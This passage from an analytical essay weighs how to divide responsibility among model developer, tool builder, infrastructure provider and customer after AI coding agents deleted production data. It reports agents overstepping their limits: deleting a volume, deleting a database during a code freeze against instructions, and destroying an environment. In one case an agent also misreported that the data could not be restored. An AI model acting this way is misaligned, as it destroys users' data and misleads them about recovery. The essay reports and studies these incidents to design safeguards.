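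Almost any one of the eleven points could have saved the data, so every party had control over the outcome, and the principle doesn't show how to divide the loss between them. Counting each party's points doesn't help, because splitting one of Railway's into two would raise its total without changing anything it did. Control also matters less when a party doesn't know what it controls. Crane chose the token, for example, but says he didn't know it could delete a volume.

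### Foresight

An argument from foresight takes that ignorance into account:

1. A party has reason to guard against a danger only if it knows of the danger or could easily have learned of it.
2. The clearer the warning, the weaker the excuse for doing nothing.
3. Responsibility should therefore fall most heavily on whoever had the clearest warning.

All four parties had some warning. Anthropic had documented overeager behaviour in the model that PocketOS's agent used. Cursor had the Plan Mode bug as a warning. PocketOS could have read Railway's warnings about account tokens and backups. Railway probably had the clearest warning, because it had already added a 48-hour delay to the same deletion in its dashboard. A customer had also asked on Railway's forum, months earlier, how to protect backups from a volume wipe.

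However, a company can foresee fewer problems by checking less carefully. Anthropic knew about the problem because it monitored its own agents, and outsiders know this because it published the results. A developer that never checked would have had less warning and so, on this argument, less responsibility. Judging a company by what it *should* have known avoids that result, but somebody then has to decide how much testing a company owes its customers, which depends largely on what the testing costs.

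### The lowest cost of prevention

Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". The argument for making that party responsible is:

1. A loss hurts somebody whoever pays for it, so it is better to prevent it at a reasonable cost than to share it out afterwards.
2. Preventing the same loss costs some parties much less than others.
3. A party that must pay for a loss has a reason to prevent it.
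4. The party that can prevent a loss most cheaply should therefore pay if it happens.

Soft deletion is a good test case because a provider can add it once for everybody or leave each customer to build its own safeguard. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, and each year 1 in 500 of them loses production data through a mistaken deletion, at an average cost of $20,000.

```
Losses with no safeguard
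  10,000 customers × 1 in 500 × $20,000       =   $400,000 a year

The provider adds soft deletion
  $150,000 to build, spread over 3 years      =    $50,000 a year
  storage and support                         =    $30,000 a year
  total                                       =    $80,000 a year

Every customer maintains its own backups
  10,000 customers × 8 hours × $50 an hour    = $4,000,000 a year
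```

If either safeguard recovers the data nine times out of ten, it prevents $360,000 of losses a year. The provider's safeguard would cost $80,000, while the customers' would cost them $4 million in total. For a single customer, a backup that costs $400 a year would prevent an average of $36 in losses from mistaken deletions, so that risk alone would not justify the expense.

If the provider's costs were the same at any size, soft deletion would pay for itself above about 2,200 customers. Railway is far larger. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an account of a break-in at Railway, describes about 100,000 workspaces as 1.85% of the total, which implies around 5.4 million workspaces, though many may be inactive.

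Liability alone may still give the provider no financial reason to prevent mistaken deletions. If its liability is capped at $1,200 per customer, the 20 deletions in this example would cost it at most $24,000 a year, much less than the $80,000 it would spend on preventing them. To justify that spending, the provider would also have to fear losing customers.

Some customers still need backups, because soft deletion cannot repair a dropped table or a provider's own mistake. If such losses affect 1 customer in 100 each year and cost $20,000 each, backups would save the average customer another $180 a year, which still doesn't justify spending $400 on them. But a company that would lose $100,000 would save $900, so it should pay for backups even if its provider offers soft deletion.

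The calculation leaves out fairness. If the provider paid for every mistaken deletion, customers would have less reason to look after their tokens, and careful customers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices. The provider might even have to compensate someone who had posted an administrator's token publicly. These problems would be smaller if the provider paid only for losses that the missing safeguard would have prevented, and the customer still bore part of the cost.

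### Promises made in marketing

Crane's case against Cursor relies mostly on what Cursor had promised:

1. A company describes its safeguards in order to win customers.
2. A customer who believes the description may reasonably do without a safeguard of its own.
3. The company profits from that trust, so it should answer for losses that it said its product would prevent.

Railway's documented 48-hour recovery window is a stronger example than Cursor's guardrails, because it was specific and did not depend on a setting. Four days after the deletion, Railway's Abdelwahab made a bolder claim, writing that the company's server for agents offers only predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". A predefined tool can still delete the wrong thing, and if one did, Railway would find it hard to blame the customer for trusting that claim.

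But a company could escape this kind of responsibility by promising nothing. If two companies sold tools that lacked the same check, the one that advertised more modestly would owe its customers less. Companies would also have a reason to publish less about their safeguards, which would leave customers worse informed. A promise should therefore be able to add to a company's responsibility, but the lack of one should not remove responsibility the company has for other reasons.

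Cost is the best guide to who should supply a safeguard, since that decision comes before anyone has done anything wrong. Control, foresight and promises are more useful for assigning blame afterwards. By those criteria, Railway bears the largest share of the blame for the immediate deletion in the PocketOS incident, because it controlled the endpoint, had already solved the problem in its dashboard, and had told customers they would have 48 hours. PocketOS was responsible for the age of its backups and shares the blame for the token with Railway. Cursor's share depends on settings that nobody has published. Anthropic's share is smaller because it controlled neither the token nor the API, but it had documented the kind of behaviour that caused the loss.

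### Changing one fact at a time

If the token could only have managed domains, Railway would have refused the agent's request and PocketOS would have lost nothing. The agent would have behaved just as badly, so Cursor and Anthropic would have had the same fault to correct, though probably nobody would have written about it. But even the narrowest ordinary token Railway offered for the job might still have let the agent delete the volume. If PocketOS had used that token and lost the volume anyway, it would have done all it could to limit the token, and Railway would bear more of the responsibility.

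**If the customer knowingly supplied full access**, Crane could no longer say that Railway's token page had misled him, and PocketOS's share of the responsibility would increase. This is roughly the case that Jacobs and the Freedom of the Press Foundation describe. The argument for soft deletion would stay the same, because people who knowingly hold full access also delete the wrong things, and giving an agent broad access isn't the same as asking for a permanent deletion.

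The git rule that the agent quoted did not mention volumes. If Crane had told the agent to delete nothing at all, the case against Cursor and Anthropic would be stronger, because a user can hardly be clearer than that. Railway's responsibility would not change, since the instruction would never have reached its server. The instruction would count in PocketOS's favor because it shows care, but also against it, because it shows that Crane had foreseen a deletion and relied on text that the agent could disregard.

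If a human contractor had sent the request, most people would blame the contractor first, and PocketOS could end the contract or sue. An agent can't pay damages or lose its job, so others have to take the contractor's share of the responsibility. Some of it belongs to the customer that put the agent to work, and some to the tool builder and the model developer, which shaped the agent's behaviour. Railway's share would be the same in either case, because it would have received the same request and destroyed the same volume.

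### Incidents in which one company had several roles

Amazon made a similar comparison with human error after its own incident. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, caused a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025 when it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon was the tool builder, the infrastructure provider and the customer.

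Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, rather than AI. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. Amazon agrees that the access controls were wrong and has since made peer review mandatory for production access. An agent's bad decision and a role that allowed it can both be causes of the same outage. The accounts do conflict over whether there was a second incident. According to The Decoder, several employees told the newspaper that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, was involved in one. Amazon calls the claim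 that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

Gizmodo conceded that a person could have made Kiro's mistake, but replied that no person did. Amazon's comparison would be convincing if agents made such mistakes no more often than engineers with the same access, but its statement gives no error rates for either. Amazon also had reason to foresee the outages, which counts against it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. A company that pushes its engineers to use an agent should expect some of them to use it on production, and one senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the access settings rather than the agent.

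In the July 2025 Replit incident, one company supplied both the agent and the hosting. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product, wrote on X that the agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden it to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that this was unacceptable and should never be possible. Besides the refund that Hua and colleagues mention, he announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. Lemkin later reported that he had restored the data, although the agent had told him he could not.

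Replit's own product connected the agent to the database, so Replit had no outside host to blame, and its customer had much less control than PocketOS did. That makes responsibility easier to assign. But Replit also holds the logs of both the agent's actions and the server's activity, so a customer who disputes Replit's version of events has no independent record to check.

It is doubtful that an agent was involved at all in a Swedish case from October 2026. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had let an AI agent onto the server that held the finished edit of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the whole season. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"), reports that the broadcaster first attributed the delay to a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement.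 Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) called the AI claims disputed on the same day.

TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the investigation found no AI involvement, and that programme director Mia Lindqvist said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but editors had to re-edit the season and TV4 moved the launch to 2027.

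TV4's version is better supported because it comes from a named executive and an investigation, although TV4 has an interest in how the story looks. Unless better evidence appears, the incident should not count as a deletion by an agent. Whoever ran the backup was responsible for making sure it worked, whether an agent or an editor deleted the show.

### Who should supply each safeguard

After the deletion, Crane listed five things that vendors should provide before connecting agents to production: confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete, tokens with narrow scopes, backups stored away from the data, published recovery commitments, and enforcement that does not depend on a system prompt. All five are reasonable, but none gives the customer any responsibility. SiliconANGLE proposes a wider "shared accountability" model, which would also settle who can stop an agent, who can prove what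 it did, and who pays.

Responsibility for secrets is the hardest to assign. If a provider or broker holds them, an agent is less likely to find them in a file, but a single break-in can expose many customers. Cooper and colleagues report that in October 2026 an attacker obtained and decrypted variables, which can include database passwords, from as many as 100,000 Railway workspaces. A provider needs some of these secrets to run its customers' applications, but it rarely needs to store a token that can delete infrastructure.

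| Safeguard | Best placed to supply it | Reason | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that stops and asks when something blocks it | Model developer, with the tool builder | They shape how the agent behaves | Crane blamed Cursor and left Anthropic's part for later |
| Holding destructive commands for approval | Tool builder | Its software has both the user's request and the command | Whether customers who turn approval off take on the whole risk |
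| Narrow tokens with clear descriptions | Infrastructure provider | Only the provider can enforce limits in its own API | Railway says that a suitable scope existed, but no ordinary token was limited to domains |
| Choosing a narrow token and removing old ones | Customer | It knows what each token is for and where it is stored | Crane says that Railway gave no warning of the token's reach |
| Separating staging from production | Customer, or the provider if it creates both | The customer decides which credentials the agent can reach | How much separation a provider should impose by default |
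| Approval through a separate channel | Infrastructure provider | The check covers every tool and script | It would interrupt automated scripts that expect deletions to run at once |
| Soft deletion | Infrastructure provider | One change protects every customer | How long to keep deleted data, and who pays for the storage |
| An independent backup | Customer | It knows which data matters and can use a second company | Crane argues that a copy which disappears with the volume should not be sold as a backup |
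| Keeping powerful secrets away from the agent | Customer, using a broker where the work justifies one | It controls the agent's workspace | Central storage keeps secrets out of files but attracts attackers |
| Records of what the agent did | Tool builder and infrastructure provider | One has the agent's commands, the other their effects | Customers may have to rely on logs held by the company they are blaming |
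| A published recovery commitment | Infrastructure provider | Only the provider knows what it can restore | Crane wants a fixed commitment, while Railway keeps disaster copies that customers cannot count on |
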